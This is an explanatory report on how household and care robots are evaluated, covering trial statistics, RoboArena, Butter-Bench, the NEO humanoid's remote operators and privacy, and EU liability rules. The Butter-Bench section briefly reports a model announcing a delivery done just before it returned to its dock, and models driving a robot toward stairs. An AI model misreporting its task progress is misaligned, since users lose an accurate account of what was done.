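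Researchers could check simulated people the way SIMPLER checks simulated rooms, by running several policies with both simulated and real users and comparing the rankings. In a small example of this from Carroll and colleagues, the agents designed around human play stayed ahead when real people replaced the simulated ones, but their lead shrank. Simulated people, like simulated rooms, may therefore be more useful for choosing a policy than for predicting how well it will work. A fair check would fit the simulated users to one group of households and compare them with real users from another, including households with small children, who are largely missing from recordings of people playing video games.

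## What trials on physical robots can show

Researchers who test a physical robot don't have to estimate how slippery a glass is. Their results still depend on which glass they use and who scores the trials, so two laboratories can get different success rates for the same policy on the same model of robot.

### Why laboratories get different results

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists object placement, camera set-up, lighting and the physical properties of objects among the causes. Someone also has to reset the scene after each attempt. If one laboratory returns the glass to a taped mark and another puts it wherever there is room, the second is running a harder test, though both may call the task "pick up the glass".

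Scoring rules also affect measured success rates. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) ran some tasks both in simulation and on real robots. The real robots were better at turning a mug the right way up, although the team had expected simulation to be easier. The simulator stopped each attempt at a fixed time, while the real robot's operator decided when to stop. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real attempts, their success rate fell to a low level similar to the simulator's.

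The researcher running the robot may also want one policy to win. If they know which policy is new, they might unintentionally favor it by giving it ten more seconds or by counting a mug left half off its coaster as a success. *Blind testing* prevents this by not telling the researcher which policy is running.

The Toyota study used blind testing throughout to find out whether a policy learns a new task better if it has first trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many other tasks. The team ran 1,800 physical trials in small sets. In each set, every policy attempted the task once from the same starting arrangement, in random order, so that a change in the light wouldn't always affect the same policy. To restore the arrangement, the operator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched an image of the desired scene laid over it.

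Operators also answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts, including some from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the operators about success in 2.3% of the attempts they checked, and on about 6% of the individual questions. The scoring is accurate enough to detect a large improvement, but it could hide a difference of one or two percentage points.

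### How many trials a comparison needs

Even if every trial were scored perfectly, chance would still affect the results. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that robotics researchers usually judge a policy on 20 to 30 physical trials. Suppose one policy lays Ana's table successfully 90% of the time and another 80%. If each gets 20 trials, the worse policy will do at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time.

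To plan a larger test, researchers choose two error rates. The *significance level* is the chance of finding a difference when there is none, usually 5%. The *power* is the chance of finding a difference that really exists, often 80%. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, each policy needs about this many trials:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For success rates of 80% and 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 trials of each policy. If laying the table takes four minutes, 400 trials take almost 27 hours, not counting the time to clear it.

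If one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, running 50 trials of each would typically produce 45 successes against 40. Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so this result wouldn't be statistically significant. A test of that size would detect the difference only about 29% of the time.

The Toyota team ran 50 physical trials for each task, policy and set of conditions. They aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, because a task that every policy passes or every policy fails can't show which policy is better. At that success rate, 50 trials per policy give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two policies only if the difference is at least about 27 percentage points.

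That helps explain the mixed results on individual tasks. Policies with broad training did better when the team pooled their results, but on the five most complex physical tasks, success rates differed significantly on only two. When the team instead measured how many steps the robot completed, four of the five showed a difference. One of those tasks was setting a breakfast table, which the policy without broad training never finished. The broadly trained policy got further with only 15% of the demonstrations.

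Comparing more policies also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally good and the 21 tests were independent, there would be a 66% chance of at least one false difference at the 5% level. The Toyota team allowed for this by dividing the 5% among the pairs in each task, a method called the *Bonferroni correction*, but they acknowledge that they didn't correct across tasks. They also tested only one trained copy of each policy, so their results don't show how much performance varies between training runs. They later found an error in how they had prepared the data for the broad training. Even so, *PhAIL* (2026), which introduces a different physical benchmark, calls their evaluation the most rigorous on real robots so far.

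Researchers can also mislead themselves by checking results as they go and stopping once their favourite policy is ahead. Badithela and colleagues developed a ranking method that remains valid whenever researchers stop. It assigns trials according to the results so far, limits the chance of any mistake in the ranking, and leaves policies unranked if the evidence is too weak. In their tests, it needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than other methods with comparable guarantees.

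The Toyota team point out that they could raise or lower their success rates by making the tasks easier or harder, so better statistics don't make those rates more meaningful to Ana. Their study is good evidence about which training method works better, but a household can't use it to predict how many glasses a robot will break.

### RoboArena

A fixed set of tasks makes policies easier to compare, but it covers very little of what people might ask a robot to do. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) let evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and scenes. The evaluators all used a Franka arm on a movable table.

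In each session, a central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each attempt from 0 to 100 for progress, chooses the better one and explains why.

The Bradley-Terry model could turn these choices into a ranking, as it does for Ana's choices between trajectories. But it assumes that every comparison is made under the same conditions, and here some tasks are much harder than others. RoboArena's version therefore estimates several hidden levels of difficulty along with each policy's ability, and allows a policy to be unusually good or bad at one level. In this version, a policy wins outright if it succeeds and the other fails. Suppose two policies succeed at an easy task 95% and 90% of the time. The better one wins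 outright in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of comparisons and the worse one in 4.5%, so most comparisons provide little evidence of which is better. If they succeed at a harder task 60% and 42% of the time, these figures rise to about 35% and 17%.

The original study collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts, and the researchers ranked all seven by average progress. RoboArena's ranking was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test, which used 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. RoboArena's ranking became fairly accurate after about 100 comparisons.

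However, the reference came from the same tasks and evaluators as RoboArena's ranking, and included the attempts that the evaluators had compared. The conventional test was at a disadvantage because it used different tasks. The study shows that a small number of comparisons can replace running every policy on every task, but it is weaker evidence that RoboArena's ranking would hold for tasks that its evaluators didn't think of.

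The policies were most reliable at simple jobs such as putting an object in a container, and did poorly on tasks that involved tools, cloth or precise alignment. According to a language model's summary of the evaluators' notes, the strongest policy still moved when told to do "absolutely nothing". Ana would need that instruction to work if the toddler walked up to the arm.

RoboArena had grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 episodes by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a listing by a company that sells robot data. A June copy of RoboArena's own data page can't confirm these figures because it shows only releases from August 2025 and February 2026. They are at least plausible, since the total would be 10,826 episodes if the 612 original sessions had seven attempts each and the rest had two.

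### How far to trust the leaderboard

In early June 2026, a policy from the Chinese company Spirit AI ranked first on RoboArena with 1,924 points, ahead of Nvidia's with 1,881, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. If these points follow the usual scale for chess ratings, a 43-point lead means Spirit's policy would beat Nvidia's in about 56% of comparisons. Confirming an advantage this small would take about 500 direct comparisons, at the same error rates as before. *PhAIL* notes that RoboArena doesn't report confidence intervals for its rankings, and Badithela and colleagues add that its method doesn't limit the chance of ranking policies in the wrong order.

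The same month, Pertsch (2026), one of RoboArena's maintainers, wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that they had found some evidence of manipulation and taken steps against it. A robotics blog post, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, reports that some teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished. Neither account identifies those responsible. Unfinished evaluations can distort a ranking even if every completed one is honest, because an evaluator who stops when a favoured policy is losing keeps that loss from being recorded. The leaderboard now marks policies with few trials, and the blog post lists Spirit's among those with low confidence.

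Errors in the leaderboard can also spread to simulators, since systems such as *RoboWorld* count agreement with it as a sign of accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced volunteers with up to 30 full-time operators. Between September and October 2026, they collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, food courts, factories and homes. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI systems. The general-purpose systems did about as well as the specialized models, though none completed tasks reliably.

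In a separate test, the researchers gave each vision-language-action model 100 demonstrations of every task. The models' rankings differed greatly between types of robot, with an agreement of 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Each type of robot also had its own tasks, which may account for some of the difference. On a humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks, but average progress ranged from 13% to 23%. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that the best model for a tabletop arm will also be best for a household humanoid.

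### Whose preference the ranking measures

RoboArena lets evaluators decide what makes one attempt better. In 11% of the original comparisons, their choice didn't match their progress scores. One evaluator gave both policies full marks for taking an object out of a bowl but preferred the one that set it down beside the bowl, because that seemed more natural. Another preferred a policy for its decisive movements.

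These judgments are useful because a success rate would miss them. But they come from people who were testing a robot arm at work and could leave when the session ended. These evaluators chose the task as well as the winner, and none of them had to live with the robot. Ben might find the decisive movements alarming if the robot were holding his glasses. Hiring full-time operators makes testing easier to sustain, but it doesn't bring the evaluators' preferences closer to Ben's. Researchers could check how much this matters by showing the same pairs of recordings to evaluators and to people who live with a robot, then comparing their choices.

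RoboArena's ranking also leaves out most of what the earlier sections called safety. Before a new policy joins the comparisons, a trained evaluator tries it in a few scenes and intervenes if it seems likely to damage the robot. Once the policy has joined, it loses points for dangerous movement only if an evaluator chooses to penalize it.

### Measuring comfort, trust and effort

Two robots that both finish laying the table have the same success rate, even if someone kept telling one of them throughout to stay away from the good glasses. User studies therefore ask people about the experience or record how those people behaved.

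Comfort is the simplest thing to ask about, but participants may be polite about a robot when its designers are standing nearby. Many have also never been near a robot before, so their answers may reflect novelty or nerves. Comfort isn't evidence of safety either, because someone can feel relaxed beside a robot arm with faulty brakes.

Trust is harder to interpret because more of it isn't always better. If the robot has carried cold water without a spill for a month, Ana may trust it to carry a boiling pan past the toddler. A study would need to compare her trust with how reliably the robot does that job, which takes hundreds of trials to measure.

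Workload ratings, like those in the study of adults with paralysis, can show when a robot succeeds only by exhausting its user. But they vary a lot between people, so one tired participant can skew the results of a small study.

Researchers can also count interventions, such as stopping the robot or taking over, without relying on anyone's memory. But people may step in less often for different reasons. They may have learned when the robot can manage alone, as some did in the museum study. If Ana stops correcting a household robot, she may be satisfied, or she may have given up. Asking her about a few times she didn't step in would help show why.

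All of these measures also need enough people. A hundred dinners with Ana and Ben would show their opinions well, but a manufacturer that wants to know what households think would still have data from only one household.

### Passing the butter

Some social behaviour can be necessary to complete a robot's task. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could deliver butter in an office by controlling a small wheeled robot with a camera and a map. The robot had no arm, so a person had to put the butter on it or take it off, and the test measured the model's decisions rather than its dexterity.

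Each of six models attempted six tasks five times. For comparison, three people controlled the same robot remotely with the same tools, without knowing the building or the tasks beforehand.

| Task | Average of the models | Best model on that task | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
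| Wait until the user confirms the pick-up | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, compared with 95% for people. Scores were lowest on the two tasks that depended most on paying attention to the user. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and was back at its charging dock six seconds later. But Claude Opus 4.1 once told the user that it would leave after they had taken the butter, and then waited.

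Five runs per model are too few to compare the models closely. A model that detected the missing user a third of the time would still have about a 13% chance of failing all five runs. But all six models failed every run, and 30 failures out of 30 are good evidence of a shared weakness. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

The scoring also didn't separate harmless failures from worrying ones. When Claude couldn't get a better view of the packages, it gave up, which counted the same as choosing the wrong package. Sharrock and colleagues acknowledge that giving no answer is often better than giving an overconfident one. They also report that the models tried to drive the wheeled robot down stairs. Telling a model that it had wheels mostly solved this. Sometimes, though, it moved closer to photograph the stairs for a warning, controlled its movements badly and rolled off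 the edge.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Falls like these happened often enough to appear in a small test, but serious injuries to people should be much rarer, and a short run of trials will probably contain none. A clean record still gives an upper limit on the risk. If each trial independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n trials without any is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

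(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 300 dinners without an injury, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 1% per dinner. A family that uses the robot every evening could still have three or four injuries a year. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 dinners without an injury. At four minutes each, these would take one robot 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous work. Even then, a million households using such a robot every evening could have ten injuries a day in total. A single injury during the trials would raise the limit to about 4.74/n, so the manufacturer would need about 474,000 dinners to get it down to 1 in 100,000.

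The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the dinners the robot will face. Three hundred dinners in one kitchen with the same two adults provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials would. If a toddler was present at only ten of them, the upper limit for dinners with a toddler is 26%. A change to the policy may make the earlier trials irrelevant.

### Dangers that researchers can't stage with people

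Engineers usually study rare failures by creating the conditions that cause them, but researchers can't have a child run at a household robot 300 times while it carries boiling water. The child could be badly burned and can't consent to the risk. Adults can agree to small risks, but a frail person who might fall is a poor candidate for testing whether a robot knocks people over. Safety trials therefore include few of the people whom a robot could hurt most.

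Dummies can stand in for children in contact tests. A dummy with force sensors can show how hard an arm hits a child-sized body or how a falling humanoid would land on it, and engineers can repeat the collision as often as they like. But a dummy doesn't grab the gripper, change direction when it hears its name or lose its balance after a small bump. The robot's cameras might also recognize a dummy more easily than a child under a tablecloth, or fail to recognize it as a person at all. Safety standards for factory robots set force limits for such tests, but those limits are based on data from adults.

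Researchers can also keep people in the trial and replace the dangerous objects with safe ones. A blunt plastic knife can show whether the robot offers the handle, and cold water can stand in for soup. Google DeepMind's researchers used props this way when they recreated the hazards from their generated videos. But the substitute has to look and behave enough like the original, because a policy as sensitive to appearance as Octo-Base may treat a plastic knife differently from a steel one. People also behave differently when they know nothing can hurt them, so the test won't show whether Ana would snatch her hand away.

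Near misses, such as a hard stop close to a person, happen without being staged and are more common than injuries. Recording them can reveal a fault early, but estimating an injury rate from them requires guesswork. For example, a robot might have 40 near misses in 4,000 dinners. If there is one injury for every 100 near misses, the risk of injury is 1 in 10,000 dinners, but if there is one for every 1,000, the risk is 1 in 100,000. Nobody can measure that ratio until injuries have happened. The robot may also fail to record the worst near misses, because it can't log how close it came to a toddler it never detected.

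A manufacturer can instead release the robot gradually, first with trained staff who can stop it, then in a few homes, then in more. If 100 homes each use it for 30 dinners without an injury, the upper limit on the risk of injury per dinner is about 0.1%, assuming the dinners are independent. At that rate, 10,000 homes could still have ten injuries every evening, so the manufacturer would have to expand more slowly or supervise more closely until it had better evidence. Early customers may also be unusually patient or have no small children, in which case the first stages would barely test the risk to the toddler.

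## Robots in homes and care facilities

Few robots have stayed in people's homes for long, and most of those were built to talk rather than to carry things. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots in care homes still handle objects little or not at all. The trials so far are therefore poor evidence about physical accidents, such as broken glasses or bruised toddlers, but they show which problems appear once the researchers have left.

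### Six weeks with a therapy robot

Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, lent Blossom to four university students with symptoms of anxiety. Blossom is the small tabletop robot that people taught to express emotions in Dennler and colleagues' study. For six weeks, it guided the students through homework exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as breathing slowly or questioning an anxious thought. The researchers asked each student to do four exercises a week, or 96 in total across the four homes.

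Blossom, a robot that costs about $400, has no screen, so the researchers' system, DART, pairs it with a laptop. A website shows the instructions and takes typed answers while the robot speaks and moves, and online servers coordinate the two. The researchers could change an exercise or notice missing data without visiting anyone.

In an earlier laboratory test of the system, 103 students each spent about 90 minutes on a session while a researcher waited outside the room. The main technical complaint was that the website sometimes still showed the robot as talking after it had finished. At home, all four students had technical problems, and the problems were more varied. Some sessions didn't save, and the website marked finished exercises as incomplete. The robot sometimes wouldn't turn on or connect, and its speech cut out. Some students had to restart an exercise or retype what they had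 written.

The system failed at times in every home, but the three students who filled in a usability questionnaire two weeks into the trial still gave it 85, 87.5 and 90 out of 100, which counts as excellent. The questionnaire mostly covers ease of use, and the students did find the website easy to use when it worked. A manufacturer that looked only at these scores would not have known about the failures.

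Three of the four students wanted to speak to the robot instead of typing. One said she spent much of the time looking at the laptop, so it wasn't clear whether she was interacting with it or the robot. The students also asked for reminders to charge the robot, and several were confused about how to restart it. One liked open conversation, while two preferred structured exercises with clear instructions. In design sessions before the laboratory test, some people had preferred typing because it gave them time to think, so the researchers kept the typing option when they later added speech.

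The four students were women aged 23 to 27, and each received a $250 gift card after finishing the study and returning the equipment. The trial shows that a simple robot can work in a home for six weeks with remote support, but not that people would keep using one without being paid. It also can't show whether the robot helped with anxiety. Stress fell during the laboratory sessions, but there was no comparison group, and people may have relaxed as they got used to the room.

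### Teaching a robot to help with care

A robot that helps an older person dress or eat will need to learn how that person likes it done, and the teacher will often be a nurse or a relative. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Georgia Tech designed to find out what such teachers struggle with. The participants care for older adults, professionally or as family, friends or neighbours, and have no background in robotics or computer science. They teach two JACO robot arms by moving them by hand.

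The experiment takes place over three visits. On the first, participants try to break a household task into separate skills, then watch videos of how an expert would divide it up and teach each part. On the second, they teach new tasks and get three kinds of feedback. A language model comments on whether their planned skills will work for other tasks, a virtual robot performs what they have taught in augmented reality, and then the real robot arms try it. On the third, they choose their own tasks and can use the same feedback. A comparison group skips the first visit.

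Moorman and colleagues ask, among other things, whether people learn to predict what the robot can do. They compare the performance a participant expects with the performance the robot achieves. If Ana expects the arms to complete 80% of a task and they complete 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The paper describes the study design but reports no results, so it does not show whether training and feedback narrow this gap.

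Because everyone receives feedback, comparing the two groups can test the training videos and practice but not the feedback. The measure also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Someone who expects 50% and gets 80% has the same 30-point gap as Ana, but Ana is more likely to leave the robot alone with a task it can't do.

The setting is the university's Aware Home, a real house used for research. It is closer to daily life than a laboratory bench, but the carers only visit, so nobody has to walk around the arms at breakfast or decide what to do with them when guests come.

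### What works in aged care

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reviewed robots used in care homes and older people's own homes. In one British care home, staff used Pepper, a humanoid with a tablet on its chest, for about an hour a day over three months, mostly with one resident at a time. Success depended on how easily the staff could adapt the activities. Unreliability and lack of time were obstacles. In follow-up work at several facilities, care workers got a simple phone app for changing what the robot did. They then used the robot more and relied less on technical staff.

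Two of the four recurring patterns in the review are controls that caregivers can use quickly and scheduled sessions. PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia, can reduce agitation and improve mood when staff run structured sessions with it, but it is less effective when they leave it in a common room. Early reports on temi, a wheeled robot for video calls, also found that residents were interested when staff scheduled the sessions and chose the content. However, staff are usually present at scheduled sessions, so some of the benefit may come from their company. The schedule also suits the staff, but a resident may want the robot at another time or not at all.

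Robots also need a fallback for when speech recognition fails. It makes more mistakes with older people, especially in a noisy room or when someone speaks hesitantly. The review recommends that the robot switch to a large on-screen prompt, then try again, then get a person to help. It should also ask for confirmation before doing something like calling an ambulance. Recognition errors matter for any robot that asks questions, because methods such as KnowNo assume that the robot receives the right answer.

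The remaining pattern is to record how often everyday faults occur, such as the robot failing to reach its charger, reacting to speech that wasn't meant for it or raising a false alarm. If a system in a home with 40 residents raises one false alarm per resident every two days, staff have 20 a day to check and might reasonably switch it off. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that this can happen to systems that work well technically.

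These patterns come from separate studies of different robots, so they are more useful as advice for planning a deployment than as measured effects. They also fit care homes better than private homes. In Ana's home, nobody is on duty to put the robot back on its charger, and in many families the relative who set it up lives somewhere else. People can also disagree about what the robot should do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that clinicians may want detailed monitoring while residents want limits on what the robot records, and that staff may want to save time while families want human contact.

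### NEO: what the company promises and what others have seen

NEO is the best-known attempt to sell a humanoid for housework. 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, began taking orders for it in late October 2025. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, which adds up to the full price in about 40 months.

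1X says that NEO works autonomously by default, but on its order page it promises early owners only "basic autonomy" that will improve over time. For chores the robot doesn't know, the owner can book an "Expert", a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and guides the robot remotely. 1X blocks cooking entirely at first.

In one of the first tests by journalists, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person controlled all of these movements, so the test did not show what the robot could do alone. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) was impressed by NEO's newer hands, which can sense touch and control their force, but wrote that NEO still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

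In January 2026, 1X presented a world model meant to do some of the work that now needs an Expert. Given a task, the model generates a short video of how the task should look and converts the video into movements. 1X claims in a press release that NEO can now act "across countless scenarios". In the company's demonstrations, NEO irons a shirt and waters plants, but pouring and drawing are still difficult, and the model takes about 12 seconds to compute 5 seconds of movement. At that rate, computing the four minutes of movement needed to lay Ana's table would take almost ten minutes.

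1X (2026) announced that it had "sold out" its first year of production, over 10,000 robots, in five days, but SMARTmania points out that buyers had only reserved them with refundable $200 deposits. Ten thousand deposits total $2 million, compared with $200 million for the same number of robots at full price.

By 30 April 2026, 1X's factory in California was in production, and the first robots were going to the company's laboratory and employees' homes. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year. On 25 October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра announced in a headline that humanoids had finally arrived in apartments, but the article, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), describes a robot that is on sale, not one that has been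 delivered. As of early November 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that a paying customer has received a NEO. Trials in employees' homes may help 1X find faults, but employees know how the robot works and have reasons to be patient with it.

Other makers may be ahead on deliveries. The Chinese company PrimeBOT began delivering its Q1 and T1 personal robots in seven cities on 1 October, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and said in November that it had built 10,000, according to *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The production figures are the company's own, and they don't show how many of the robots are in homes or whether any do housework. In the same article, the founder of Unitree, one of the largest humanoid makers, expects commercial services to adopt robots before households do.

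### When a person is controlling the robot

Ana wants help preparing for a dinner with guests, which 1X gives as an example of a job for an Expert. The human operator would know to put the plates the right way up, notice the toddler under the table and understand that Ana wants the table set quickly but without throwing the forks. But Ana would have had to book the session in advance, and her guests arrive in ten minutes.

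The operator also doesn't know that the blue plates are for guests. The operator can ask, but Ana may have to explain it again if a different Expert comes each time. NEO may also pick up the operators' habits, since SMARTmania reports that every session helps train NEO's AI model. If operators hurry because other customers are waiting, NEO may learn to hurry in Ben's kitchen.

Remote operation also makes success rates hard to interpret. Suppose Ana's robot has 100 chores in a month. It does 60 easy ones alone and completes 54, and operators do the other 40 and complete 38, so Ana sees 92 done. If the robot alone would have completed only 10 of the operators' 40 chores, its success rate without help would have been 64%. Nobody can work out that 64% from Ana's 92%, or from the robot's 90% on the chores it did alone, because the operators took the difficult ones. A useful report would give the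 share of all requested chores that the robot finished without help, and the hours operators spent.

Safety records have the same problem. A year without an accident might mean that the policy is safe, or that someone in a headset kept stopping the robot. If 1X later reduces the number of operators, the old record won't show how safe the new arrangement is. Remote control also adds risks, as when the humanoid at the Beijing conference lost its connection and collapsed.

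### A preference that the robot itself strains

Ana may want the table laid and no strangers looking into her dining room, but she can't fully have both with a remotely operated robot. NEO's operator can hear through the robot and see through two wide-angle cameras in its head, at about adult eye level, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

1X offers several protections. An Expert can connect only at a time the owner has booked, and only after the owner approves by voice or phone. Lights round the robot's ears change colour while someone is connected. The company promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. These measures are sensible but are still promises, and independent tests would be needed to show how reliably the blurring works.

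These safeguards leave gaps even if they all work. Blurring hides Ana's face but not the letters on her table, and it might keep a careful operator from seeing that she looks alarmed. If she marks the bathroom as off limits, NEO can't clean it, even when no operator is connected. Ana can consent to a session, but her guests may not know what the coloured lights mean, and the toddler's parent may object to a stranger watching the child. Asking guests before they arrive would be better than relying on the lights.

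Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 supply data from their homes so that the company can improve the robot. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's assurance that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build a profile of the owner. Owners can opt out, and the robot is still supposed to work if they do, although it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers during autonomous work. The servers are not meant to keep that data.

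Such assurances can fail, as they did with the Roomba robot vacuum. In 2020, development versions took pictures in testers' homes to train the vacuum's AI, and gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but some of the workers shared pictures, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The vacuum's maker, iRobot, and the labelling company both called the sharing a breach of contract.

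If the households that care most about privacy opt out of sharing recordings, 1X will train NEO mostly on data from homes where people care less about privacy. The robot could then become good at its tasks but not at doing them discreetly.

### Why makers want operators anyway

Makers have a reasonable case for using remote operators, because an unsupervised robot that can do only a few chores is of little use, while one with an operator can do more from the first day. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) takes this approach with AIR, a factory humanoid on wheels. An operator controls AIR at the start of each new job, and the robot learns from the recordings until it can work alone, typically within a month, according to the company. The operator then stays available for anything unfamiliar. This is a sensible way to introduce a control policy that isn't yet reliable, but AIR's results don't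 suggest that a home robot would learn as fast. A factory job repeats thousands of times in the same place, with staff who know about the cameras.

Real homes are also the best place to collect data on household conditions, because every family owns different things and keeps moving them around, which simulators and laboratories reproduce badly. For some owners, the help may be worth the intrusion. For example, a person with severe paralysis who already has carers in the house every day might prefer a remote operator for small jobs and feel more independent as a result.

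1X has also been open with NEO's buyers about its operators. By contrast, when Tesla showed its Optimus humanoids serving drinks at an event in October 2024, Elon Musk didn't mention on stage that people were controlling part of what they did. NEO's owners can also control the robot themselves from anywhere with an app and a headset. A daughter could help her father find his glasses this way, and she would know his habits better than any Expert. He would still need a way to refuse, since not everyone wants their children to be able to look in.

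Whether remote help can last depends partly on cost. If each of 10,000 owners booked one hour a week, 1X would need about 250 operators working 40 hours a week. The company therefore has a strong incentive to make the robot more autonomous. That would be good if the robot's control policy improves, but removing the operators before then would be dangerous. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* argues that no manufacturer has yet shown that a general-purpose robot can do varied housework well enough for people to pay these prices.

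### Who answers for a robot that keeps learning

A robot that learns from its owner or receives new software no longer exactly matches the product tested before sale. Several provisions of European law address such changes, and these rules will matter for NEO, which 1X plans to sell outside the United States from 2027.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could foreseeably arise as a machine's behaviour changes in intended ways. A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Before a product goes on sale, an independent body must assess any self-changing machine-learning system in it that performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that an arm can stop.

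These rules are easier to apply to an arm that tightens screws than to a robot that is supposed to do whatever Ana asks, and they may not cover her robot at all. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's separate laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. Regulators or courts may have to decide whether a humanoid that does the dishes is a household appliance. The exclusion is less likely to apply to the same robot in a care home.

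Under the regulation, a business that modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan also takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a hazard that needs new protective measures. Manufacturers presumably plan for users to teach a robot where the plates go, but a care company that retrained its robots to lift residents out of bed could take on those duties.

If a robot injures someone, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is likely to matter more. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't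 exist when the product was sold, unless the defect came from a software update under its control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer.

If an update made Ana's robot swing its elbow wider and the elbow hit the toddler, the manufacturer would probably be liable. If a remote operator swung the elbow, the robot may not have been defective, and the family might have to rely on ordinary negligence law, under which employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes. If the robot had learned the movement from an operator months earlier, the movement could again be a product defect.

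The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including human oversight and monitoring after sale. A high-risk system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented in the original one, but other changes may require one. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. Whether a home robot counts as high-risk depends on what it does and which product laws apply to it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe a grey zone in which robots that influence an older person's care are sold for private homes as lifestyle products, while a care home using similar technology may have to follow health or medical-device rules.

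China has a register of humanoid robots. A register can help investigators trace a machine to its maker, but after an accident they would also need to know which software it was running and whether a person was controlling it. The Machinery Regulation requires some learning machines to record their safety decisions and keep the data for a year, but only so that the authorities can check compliance. None of these European rules will protect NEO's first customers, who will be in the United States. Before letting the robot near a child, they could ask 1X whether it records who is controlling the robot and whether customers can see that record.
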